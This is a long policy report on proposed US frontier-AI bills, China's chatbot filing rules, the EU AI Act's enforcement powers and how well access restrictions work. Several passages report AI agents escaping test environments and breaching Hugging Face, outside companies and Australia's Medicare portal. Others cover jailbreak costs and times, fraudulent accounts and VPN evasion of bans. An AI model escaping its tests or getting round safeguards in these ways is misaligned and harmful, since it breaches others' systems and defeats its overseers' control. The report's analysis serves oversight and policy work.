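By December the proposals were very different. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would each set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The table also includes a Senate draft described in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

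| Bill | Stage | Who evaluates models | Power to block | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | Introduced in July, since revised | Independent organisations | Emergency orders | July text overrode them; revision keeps stronger ones |
| SAFE AI Act (Beyer, Jacobs, Maloy) | Discussion draft, December | Government staff inside companies | Commerce secretary can block a release | States may go further |
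| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Introduced 3 December | Independent organisations | No release without approval | Keeps stronger ones |
| Senate draft | Reported in September | Not reported | Government can block unsafe models | Overrides them |

#### The FRONTIER Act

The July version of this bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, which is also California's threshold. Larger companies have more duties. Developers that have earned over $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years must publish a framework and hire an auditor. Those with over $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending must also hire a licensed verification organisation, which reports on them at least every six months. This partly answers the objection that computing power is a poor measure of danger, because the heaviest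 duties depend on spending. But the bill still doesn't cover small, efficient models below the threshold, and the regulator may raise the threshold but not lower it.

Under the bill, the Commerce secretary could stop the development, release or internal use of a model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk", but companies would not need approval before a release. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon, committing an attack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

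An order would go through these steps:

1. The secretary issues a provisional order after a preliminary assessment. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent.
2. The provisional order lasts at most 45 days. The developer has ten days to request a hearing, and the secretary must decide the case within 30 days of the request. The government has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
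3. To continue the restriction, the secretary issues a final order with written reasons and publishes it. This lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it only by finding again that the danger exists.
4. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which may overturn it if it is arbitrary or unlawful.

Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so deliberately could go to prison for up to ten years.

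These rules would have given Anthropic more protection than it had in June. It would have received a description of the danger and the conditions for lifting the order, and Congress would have received a copy within three days. But except on constitutional grounds, courts could not review a provisional order until a final one replaced it. Lutnick's restrictions on Fable lasted 18 days, and the secretary could have imposed them for that whole period by provisional order, without a judge examining the evidence.

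Amazon's finding also might not have met the definition. Help with a cyber weapon counts only if it "is not publicly available". Anthropic could have pointed out that Kimi K2.7, which anyone can download, produced the same results. But a separate clause exempts information only if the public can get it from a source other than an AI model, so the government could have replied that Kimi did not count. Congress would need to settle this, because the same question will come up whenever an open-weight model catches up with a closed one.

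The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue if an official used any other method. Anthropic has proposed a law with the same thresholds of 50 deaths and $1 billion, which would also make the Commerce Department effectively the only agency able to stop a model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*. Anthropic, which suffered from the June directive, has an obvious interest in such a clause, but other developers would benefit equally.

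However, the clause applies only when officials justify their action by citing imminent catastrophic risk. In June, Lutnick's stated reason was that foreign military intelligence might obtain the models. A future secretary could give the same reason and keep using export controls. The clause would also do little about informal requests, like the one that delayed GPT-5.6, because a developer that complies with a request has no order to challenge.

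Open-weight models get no exemption. Publishing the weights of an existing model counts as a substantial modification, so the developer would have to publish a new risk report. An emergency order would also cover altered versions of a model and later models trained largely on its outputs. The order would bind the developer and anyone who knowingly acts with the developer, but not someone unconnected to them who had already downloaded the weights and was working alone.

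The July text barred states from imposing new disclosure, auditing or incident reporting duties on developers for catastrophic risks. It expressly barred states from requiring developers to get approval before releasing a model. Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, has since revised the bill so that it no longer overrides stronger state laws. Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who introduced the original, is still in talks with her but has not formally joined the new version.

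#### The SAFE AI Act

The SAFE AI Act would set stricter pre-release rules. Government evaluators working inside AI companies would test models before the companies deployed them, even internally. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable for unintended harm their models did to outsiders. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three bills, partly because the regulator could limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require human oversight of AI research.

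This would remove much of the guesswork about what officials want. The government would have standards to test against, which it seems to have lacked in June. The sponsors promise due process and call the bill "a floor – not a ceiling" for state law, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). They describe its scope only as frontier models and mention no exception for open weights.

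#### The MONITOR Act and the Senate draft

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the only one of the four that would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues write that this would in effect formalise the Trump administration's present approach. That description fits GPT-5.6, but nobody has shown that the models released since August needed approval, so the bill may be a bigger change than they suggest.

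If the bill covers open-weight models, a licence would matter most for them, because approval would come before anyone could download the weights. Under an emergency power, officials would have to notice the danger and issue an order before the weights were released. In their comparison, Hashim and colleagues mention no exemption for open weights in this bill either.

The Senate's September draft would let the government block unsafe models and would impose a duty of care on developers, requiring them to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. In return, companies would no longer have to follow separate state AI laws. Stan does not say which models the draft would cover or how it would treat open weights.

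A narrower bill deals with whether a developer could obey an order. Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). Anthropic had that ability in June, but no developer has it for downloaded copies of an open-weight model.

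### The chances of passage

Congress has a poor record of passing AI bills. House committees approved 11 over the summer, but none had reached a vote of the full House by mid-September, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. That month, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing their leaders for a vote on their own bill, according to Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. Nix (2026), in *The Fight to Rein In AI Is Dividing Washington*, still found little agreement among lawmakers about what to do.

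The November elections improved the odds by giving Democrats control of both houses from January 2027. In October, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a framework for catastrophic AI risks, which Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes. The present bills will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January, but their sponsors can reintroduce them within days.

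Getting Donald Trump's signature is the harder part of enacting a bill. Ending debate in the Senate usually takes 60 votes, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses, so Democrats would need many Republican votes to pass a bill over his objection. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah. LegiScan's bill-tracking entry *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors for the original version of that bill.

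Trump has reason to accept an emergency power, because his administration has already blocked one model and a statute would put the next attempt on firmer legal ground. He has less reason to accept a clause that stops him from acting in other ways, or a release licence, since he signed an order in June that disclaimed one. State law may be the biggest obstacle, because the three newest bills all leave stronger state laws in force and the federal government, as CSIS notes, has opposed state regulation of frontier AI.

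A compromise would probably give the federal government power to block dangerous models in exchange for some limit on state laws, like the September draft. Democrats have less need to offer that exchange than they did before the election, but they still need the president's support. An emergency power on these terms has a reasonable chance of becoming law before the 2028 election, perhaps as part of a larger bill that Trump wants to sign. A general licensing requirement for releases is unlikely while he is in office, unless a serious AI incident changes his mind or persuades enough Republicans to override his veto.

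Even if the SAFE AI Act became law quickly, it might not affect releases for some time. Most of it would take effect 18 months later, though the emergency power would start almost immediately. If Trump signed the bill in July 2027, developers would not have to meet its safety standards until January 2029, the month his term ends.

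## What do other governments require before the public gets a model?

In China, a company can't open a chatbot to the public until the internet regulator has accepted it, which is close to the release licence that Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act would create in the United States. The European Union doesn't approve models in advance, but since August 2026 its executive, the European Commission, has had powers to get a model off the European market. Britain tests models before release only if their developers agree.

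These rules apply to models that a company wants to offer. But in June, a US government order led Anthropic to stop offering Fable 5 in other countries.

### China's filing system

China regulates public AI services rather than the underlying models. Its Interim Measures on generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023 and cover services for the public in mainland China, but not research or a company's internal use. A provider must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, if its service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, as almost any popular chatbot could.

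In China, the developer of a new chatbot files the algorithm with the central Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and the generative AI service with the provincial office, according to Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) in *Cybersecurity 2026*. Makers of apps that call a model which has already passed only have to register with the local office, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information*. A live product must display the model's name and its filing or registration number.

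Filing is more than a formality, because officials question the models themselves and can reject them. An employee of one developer told the Financial Times in 2024 that its model failed the first time for no clear reason and took months to pass. The term "de facto licensing" fits this system better than the American one, because the requirement is publicly known and applies to every public chatbot.

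The test is mainly about the content of answers. A technical standard from February 2024, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative AI Service*, lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group is content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state. The others are discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. The main thresholds are:

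- The developer writes at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks. When people check a sample of 1,000 answers, at least 90% must be acceptable.
- The model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that it should not answer.
- It may refuse no more than 5% of another set, which includes questions about China's political system and history. A developer therefore can't pass by building a model that avoids politics altogether.

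A national standard replaced this document in November 2025 and largely carries it forward.

The 2024 standard tells developers to pay attention to malware, biological weapons and models that copy themselves, but it sets no test or pass mark for them. A model could pass every threshold above and still be very good at hacking. The US National Security Agency's classified test measures hacking ability but not a model's answers about politics.

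The number of approved services has grown quickly. Cui (2025) reported in China Daily that 64 had passed by December 2023 and 302 a year later. The total reached 748 by the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). It was 796 at the end of February 2026, and Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* adds 72 for March and April, for a total of 868. The system lets many products through, but these figures don't give a pass rate because the CAC announces only the services that passed.

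The system has delayed some well-known products. Baidu, the Chinese search company, presented its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but could not open it to everyone until 31 August, after the first approvals. Apple's AI features reached American iPhones in October 2024 but were still unavailable in mainland China a year later. The Financial Times reported in June 2025 that the CAC was holding up Apple's application because of trade tensions with the United States. If so, China has used the approval process for a purpose unrelated to product safety.

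The 2024 standard also requires a company that builds a public service on another developer's model to choose one that has been through the filing process. This rules out American and other foreign models whose developers haven't filed them.

China's system hasn't kept capable Chinese models from the public. Xinhua's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025) lists DeepSeek among the services that passed. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, which found the same flaws that Fable 5 did in Anthropic's comparison, is open-weight. China does permanently withhold one capability, candid discussion of its politics.

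Chinese law also makes users easier to trace. Providers of "deep synthesis" services, which generate or alter text, images, audio or video, must verify each user's identity through a phone number, identity card or similar record, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China*. Anyone with a phone number can pass, so this isn't vetted access, but a provider with these records could cut off a particular group much more easily than Anthropic could in June.

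### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, puts the strictest duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk that comes from a model's most advanced capabilities and could spread widely, for example by endangering public health or security. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. According to its questions and answers on the law, the European Commission can add other models on grounds such as their tested capabilities, number of users or access to tools, so it can also cover small but capable models.

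Under *Article 55*, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, the developer of such a model must:

1. evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods, including attempts to make it misbehave
2. assess and reduce systemic risks that may arise from its development, sale or use
3. report serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission's AI department, without undue delay
4. protect the model and the computers it runs on against attack and theft.

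The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Developers can show that they comply by following the Code, which is voluntary. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it. Under its safety chapter, signatories must write a report on each new model's risks before the model goes on the market and give the AI Office access to the report by launch.

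Under the Code, a developer decides whether its own model is safe enough, much as it does under California's SB 53, and does not have to wait for the AI Office to reply before releasing it. The Commission can challenge that decision afterwards, and the EU's powers to do so are much stronger than California's.

### The Commission's powers since August

*Article 92* of the EU's AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a model if a company's documents don't show whether it complies, or if officials want to investigate a systemic risk. The office can demand access to the model, including its source code, and appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation.

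Detailed rules adopted on 20 July go much further. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), officials can ask for the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it and every level of access that the developer's employees have. Officials can also make the company switch off any logging that would record their tests. This reduces the risk that a developer learns the test questions and trains its next model to pass.

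*Article 93*, in the European Commission's edition, allows the Commission to "request" that a company limit a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can request safety measures to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern". The clause on withdrawal doesn't repeat this condition, so the Commission could argue that it only needs to show that withdrawal is necessary and appropriate.

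A request under Article 93 carries a legal penalty for noncompliance, unlike the US government's request to OpenAI in June. A company that fails to comply can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. For a developer with €30 billion in revenue, the maximum would be €900 million. The company has a right to be heard before it is fined, with at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

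The July rules also let the Commission order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. These measures may include "preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". The Commission only has to find that, at first sight, the company has broken the Act. On paper, it can already stop a launch, which no US federal agency has clear authority to do.

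A developer would have a reasonable argument against such an order. The Commission wrote these rules under two clauses of the Act that let it set detailed arrangements for evaluations and fines, and neither mentions emergency bans. A court might decide that the Commission gave itself a power that the EU's legislators had not granted, or it might treat interim orders as a normal part of enforcement.

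The Commission does not appear to have used any of its powers to restrict a model. In early December a spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" to OpenAI and Anthropic (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Lucilla Sioli, who directs the AI Office, had earlier said it might restrict a model's availability "in extreme cases" (Agence Europe, *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models*).

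The AI Office is also small for the job. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when its enforcement powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* gives a similar number for staff working on AI safety. These staff would have to examine models from every leading developer, several of which release a new one every few months.

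### What privacy regulators have done

European privacy regulators have kept AI products from the public without using the AI Act. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. It said OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data to train ChatGPT and did not check users' ages. OpenAI switched ChatGPT off in Italy and restored it about four weeks later, after adding privacy information and an age check. In January 2025 the same authority took action against DeepSeek.

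In June 2024 Meta postponed the launch of its AI assistant in Europe after Ireland's regulator asked it to delay training on Facebook and Instagram posts. Meta launched it there in March 2025. The nine-month delay was far longer than GPT-5.6's.

Regulators took these actions to protect the people whose data the companies used, and the products came back once the companies had changed how they handled that data. Still, the actions show that European officials can remove a chatbot from a national market and that large companies will comply.

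### Does the AI Act cover models still in testing?

The AI Act's first serious challenge concerns models that escaped from their developers' tests. This summer an OpenAI agent broke out of its test environment and hacked the hosting site Hugging Face. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. In September Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a security test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

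Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Stanciuc, citing a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources, writes that formal proceedings could begin in December or slip to January.

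The companies' best defence is Article 2(8), which exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, described the Act to Soares as product legislation. It applies less clearly to a model still in the laboratory than to one already on sale. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research or prototyping before they reach the market.

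The Commission maintains that the duties apply from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. Article 55 partly supports this, since it includes risks that come from a model's development. A developer could still argue that the duties begin only when it puts the model on the market.

Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, takes a position between these two, reading Article 2(8) as exempting only what happens before a model goes into use anywhere, including inside the company. Once employees use it for ordinary work, the Act could apply even though the public has never seen it. A separate exemption for scientific research would be narrow and would not cover research aimed at improving products. Pistillo still calls the matter an open question. The European Commission's *General FAQ* similarly extends the rules to models used in internal processes that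 are essential for providing a service to others.

The outcome may therefore depend on details that the companies have been asked about but that are mostly not public. If a model was already on sale in Europe when it escaped, Article 2(8) does little to help its developer, because the exemption covers only the period before release. If it was a prototype used only in the test, the Commission's case looks weak. A case about late reporting might be easier to prove. Soares writes that OpenAI failed to submit a report required by the Act after an incident in May, when its models got out of a test and interacted with RubyGems, a library of shared software.

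Even a successful case might not keep a model from the public. Withdrawing a product from the market doesn't affect a prototype that was never on the market. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a company could also say it had shut down the model and moved on to another. Pandit suggested that regulators could instead restrict models' internet access until developers had fixed the safety problems. That would address the escapes more directly, without customers noticing a change.

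### Voluntary testing in Britain

Britain has more experience of testing frontier models than the EU but much less legal power over them. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading companies agreed that governments should test new models before release. Britain's AI Security Institute has worked under that agreement since, and by the end of 2024 it was testing models from Anthropic and OpenAI before launch.

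AISI depends on developers' goodwill for access to their models. Only OpenAI, for example, could supply the Astra models without their cyber safeguards. AISI could lose this access if the unpublished US framework bars developers from sharing models with foreign governments. AISI publishes findings that can embarrass a company, but it doesn't decide whether the model goes on sale. OpenAI was already selling both Astra models when AISI announced its results.

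Before it won the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the companies that build the most powerful models. The King's Speech that July, which sets out the government's plans for legislation, repeated the promise in vaguer terms. A year later, ministers had not published a bill. A law might make testing compulsory, but developers may share less with AISI if it can use the results against them.

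### Australia after the Medicare breach

Australia decided against new mandatory rules in December 2025. Its National AI Plan relied instead on existing laws and a new safety institute. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance system. The government learned of the breach only in September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

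Judging by the headline, tougher rules were still being planned in November. A duty to report such incidents quickly would address the complaint about the three-month silence. Keeping models from the Australian public would not necessarily have prevented the breach, because an agent running abroad can reach an Australian website even if Australians can't buy the model.

### What US restrictions did abroad

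The June directive cut off foreign customers as completely as Americans, although foreign governments had no part in the decision. The AI Act could not help customers in Europe. It lets the Commission remove a model from Europe but doesn't require a company to sell one there, and a European court could hardly order Anthropic to break US export law.

Access to Mythos was uneven before that and became more uneven afterwards. Besides Britain's AISI, Anthropic offered access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, as Agence Europe reported. But the users approved on 26 June were reportedly all US companies and federal agencies. A German power company or a French hospital might have run the same software as an American one, with the same flaws, but it had no comparable help finding them for at least four more days.

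US controls could also conflict with EU law. Since August the Commission has been able to demand a model's weights and fine a developer that refuses. Under the June directive, a developer would have needed a US licence to give weights to officials in Brussels. Lutnick lifted the controls a month before the EU's powers began, so no company has had to choose which law to obey. If he restored them during a European investigation, a developer might have to break one side's law to comply with the other's.

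The experience has strengthened the case for national or European models. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge of technology, said in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity* that Europe "cannot rely only on non-European solutions" for capabilities critical to its security. She acknowledged that it would be costly for Europe to build its own frontier models.

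A European model would protect against a sudden cut-off only to the extent that it could replace the models that were cut off. Anthropic's older models kept working abroad throughout the June ban, so foreign customers still had a capable assistant and lost only the newest capabilities. A European model a year behind the frontier would not have replaced those. It would be more useful against a broader American ban that also covered older models. Nobody in Washington has proposed one, but European governments can no longer rule it out.

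## How well do access restrictions work?

The safeguards on the best-protected models make misuse slow and expensive, but skilled people can still break them. Identity checks and regional bans have been easier to get round. Vetted access gives approved defenders abilities that the public versions lack, but their head start has been much shorter than the time most organisations take to repair their systems.

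### What a safety margin costs

A classifier can err by letting a harmful request through or by blocking a harmless one. Developers decide how suspicious a request must look before the classifier blocks it. If they lower that threshold, the classifier misses fewer attacks but blocks more harmless requests. Anthropic calls the probably harmless requests that it blocks anyway a "safety margin", and it made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

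This table uses invented numbers to illustrate the trade-off for a hypothetical model that gets 10 million requests a day, 1,000 of them harmful.

| Illustrative setting | Harmful requests caught | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow margin | 90% | 100 a day | 0.1%, or about 10,000 a day |
| Wide margin | 99% | 10 a day | 3%, or about 300,000 a day |

The wide margin blocks 90 more harmful requests a day, but it also blocks 290,000 more harmless ones, or about 3,200 for each extra harmful request. Only about one in 300 blocked requests is harmful, so the developer can't treat everyone it blocks as an attacker.

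Attackers can also keep trying. If every attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, but repetition still improves an attacker's chances, which is why developers also look for accounts that keep trying.

SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested two OpenAI models with their safeguards on. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66.2% of the biology requests that SecureBio thought a model should refuse, and allowed 99% of the harmless ones. GPT-6 Astra refused 82.9% and allowed 95.3%. Astra let through about half as many harmful requests as Sol but blocked nearly five times as many harmless ones.

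Astra's answers to the 17% of requests it failed to refuse would not all have helped someone build a weapon, since SecureBio has noted that such answers vary in risk. In its own test, OpenAI rated 99.8% of Astra's responses to the most severe biology requests as safe, even without the classifiers. The two tests used different requests, so both results can be right, but SecureBio's test is the better check on OpenAI's policy because an outsider decided what the model should refuse.

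Because of Fable 5's wide margin, some people who asked about symptoms or wanted to understand their lab results were switched to a weaker model. In August Anthropic narrowed the biology safeguards, and in its tests the number of biology requests switched to a weaker model fell by about 85%, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Unless the change also let dangerous requests through, most of the earlier switches were unnecessary.

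The cyber safeguards also affect work unrelated to hacking. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Fable scored 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench, a test of tasks done on a computer's command line. Anthropic attributes the gap to the cyber safeguards in a footnote, as paddo (2026) points out in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz defends the arrangement in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. He argues that Anthropic was never going to give the public Mythos, so without Fable everyone would have had the older Opus in every session instead of 5% of them. This is a good argument for most customers, but a weaker one for people whose whole job triggers the classifiers. Fable 5's classifiers are meant to block penetration testing, in which a company pays someone to try to break into its systems, and hunting for bugs in return for rewards. Anthropic accepts that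 both are everyday security work and expects to block them until it can better limit access to "known good actors".

### How hard the safeguards are to break

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak, which gets past a model's safeguards for a whole class of harmful tasks. In December 2025, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* described a 40-fold difference in the effort required for two models released six months apart. The time rose from minutes to several hours, according to the government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. AISI still found a way around the safeguards of every system it tested.

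In the most recent test for which AISI has published a time, it took six hours to find a jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in spring 2026. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request in the test, including tasks with many steps, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking how well the final version held up. AISI had reported a similar time in December, so the published times don't show that safeguards kept improving at the earlier rate. AISI hasn't published times for Fable 5 or either Astra model.

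A model can also be well protected against some requests and poorly against others. A member of AISI's red team, which simulates attacks on AI systems, said in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, that some developers' latest models took about 30 minutes to break and others about five hours. Jailbreaks for requests that developers had put less effort into blocking took about ten minutes. Hours of expert work may become a less useful measure of protection, because in February AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

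For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI ran several hundred thousand automated prompts against four models and estimated how many dollars an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. It defined this as a technique that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field, such as biology or hacking.

| Model | Developer | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
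|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | $24 for cyber, $58 for every field tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | Under $300 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | None found; probably above $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | None found; probably above $14,000 |

FAR.AI's comparison is the best independent one available, and it shows that good safeguards depend on investment. Other developers already had defences against every type of attack FAR.AI found. But its toolkit simulates an attacker with little skill. An expert could find many more jailbreaks in some of the models, and $14,000 is a small sum for a criminal gang or an intelligence service.

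FAR.AI concludes that the frontier model with the weakest safeguards largely determines everyone's security, since an attacker refused by one model will try another. But switching models helps only if the other model can do the task. An attacker looking for a new flaw in a hardened system gains little from jailbreaking a model that can't find one.

The developers' own results are more favourable. In Anthropic's automated tests, attackers succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5 and 56.6% against Opus 4.8, according to SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*. Outsiders competing for rewards made about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours and found two jailbreaks that worked on particular tasks, but no universal one. Amazon's researchers found another narrow jailbreak within two days of the launch. A hacker also claimed to have broken the model, but Anthropic denied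 it, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*.

OpenAI hired four private organisations to attack Astra, and none found a jailbreak serious enough to meet the company's criteria. OpenAI's own automated searches did find new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and the company says it has put defences in place against them. OpenAI's test of how often Astra refuses cyber jailbreaks probably exaggerates the improvement over Sol, because the company chose prompts designed to defeat its earlier models. But the test also left out the classifiers and monitoring that protect the product people use.

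### Misuse seen in practice

The clearest public case of a serious cyberattack using a commercial model predates Mythos. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to try to spy on about 30 organisations. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work. The group broke into a few of its targets before Anthropic closed the accounts.

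In other cases the model has helped much less. In January 2025 police in Las Vegas said that a soldier who had blown up a truck outside a hotel had asked ChatGPT about explosives. OpenAI replied that the model had given him only information already public online. The attacks that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre described in November 2026 used known software flaws.

None of these cases required a "Critical" model. They are evidence that people misuse whatever models they can get, but they can't be used to estimate how often the safeguards on the newest models fail. Developers know only about the misuse they detect, and successful attackers have no reason to report the rest.

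### Identity checks and false accounts

Most people can open an AI account with an email address or phone number and a means of payment, but companies ask for more when the risk is higher. Since April 2025, OpenAI has required some businesses that use its API to verify themselves with a government ID before using certain advanced models. Individuals must also prove their identity to get its vetted cyber access, and must turn on stronger account security to use Daybreak Blue.

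These checks take some time and privacy from honest users and shut out people without an accepted document. They also verify only who opened an account. OpenAI's list of threats includes stolen accounts of trusted users and attackers who spread a harmful project over several accounts so that each step looks harmless.

Illegal resale makes the problem worse. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that three Chinese AI companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. One network that resold access had run more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. The figures come from Anthropic and concern its competitors, but they suggest that a well-funded customer can replace accounts faster than a developer closes them.

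A business customer creates a similar blind spot, because thousands of people may use its product through one account. OpenAI lets such customers attach an identifier to each user's requests, so that it can block one person without blocking the rest. It gives accounts it considers risky a version of Astra that refuses more requests. This works against someone who has already attracted attention, but an attacker with a new account starts with a clean record. OpenAI calls action against accounts "a coarse tool" and accepts that it will sometimes affect legitimate defenders.

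Checking nationality is even harder, as Anthropic found in June. The export ban reliably kept foreigners from using Fable 5 only because it kept Americans from using it too.

### Regional bans

OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in China or Russia. Developers enforce such bans mainly by checking a user's internet address, phone number and payment details. A virtual private network (VPN) gets around the address check by making traffic appear to come from another country, and resellers can supply phone numbers and payment details.

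In *Where there's a will there's a way*, Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy trained a program to recognise words that early versions of ChatGPT overused, such as "delve", and applied it to scientific papers posted online before peer review. By August 2023, about 12.6% of the papers showed signs of ChatGPT. The share was higher in countries where OpenAI did not offer the service, and the gap appeared before China had a widely available chatbot of its own. Use was also higher in countries under the ban when comparing only Asian countries where English is not an official language, which probably had similar demand for help with writing.

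The study covers scientists polishing their English in 2023, when checks were looser, so it can't show how many people a ban would deter from using today's models. State-backed users have also gained access despite restrictions. In February 2024 OpenAI and Microsoft said they had closed accounts belonging to hackers linked to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. OpenAI didn't sell its services in any of those countries. The people behind the 2025 spying campaign used Claude despite Anthropic's ban on China.

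Regional bans probably work better against businesses. A large Chinese company can't openly build a product on Claude if Anthropic may cut it off at any moment. In September 2025, Anthropic extended its ban to companies anywhere whose majority owners are in countries such as China. But these bans mostly stop law-abiding firms, so they do little for a government that wants to keep a model from foreign spies.

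### Vetted access

The public version of a model can complete far fewer cybersecurity requests than the version for vetted users. OpenAI tested how often Astra completed requests to write a proof-of-concept exploit, which defenders use to confirm that a flaw is real. The public version completed 2.4% of them, and Daybreak Blue, the vetted version, completed 92%. For simulated attacks on a customer's own systems, the figure rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. OpenAI still withheld most of the riskiest work from approved users, who got full answers to only 3.5% of its most advanced test requests.

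These figures come from OpenAI, but they are consistent with Anthropic's practice. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 were still one model with different safeguards in November, according to *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026). An attacker who obtains a vetted account therefore doesn't need a jailbreak for many tasks.

People outside the programme have reached a model restricted to vetted users at least once. Members of a Discord group found Mythos Preview between its announcement in April and the expansion of Project Glasswing in June by combining a contractor's access with a guess at the model's web address, according to the blog post *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026). Vetting failed because of ordinary poor security, and every organisation that joins a programme brings more contractors and passwords to protect.

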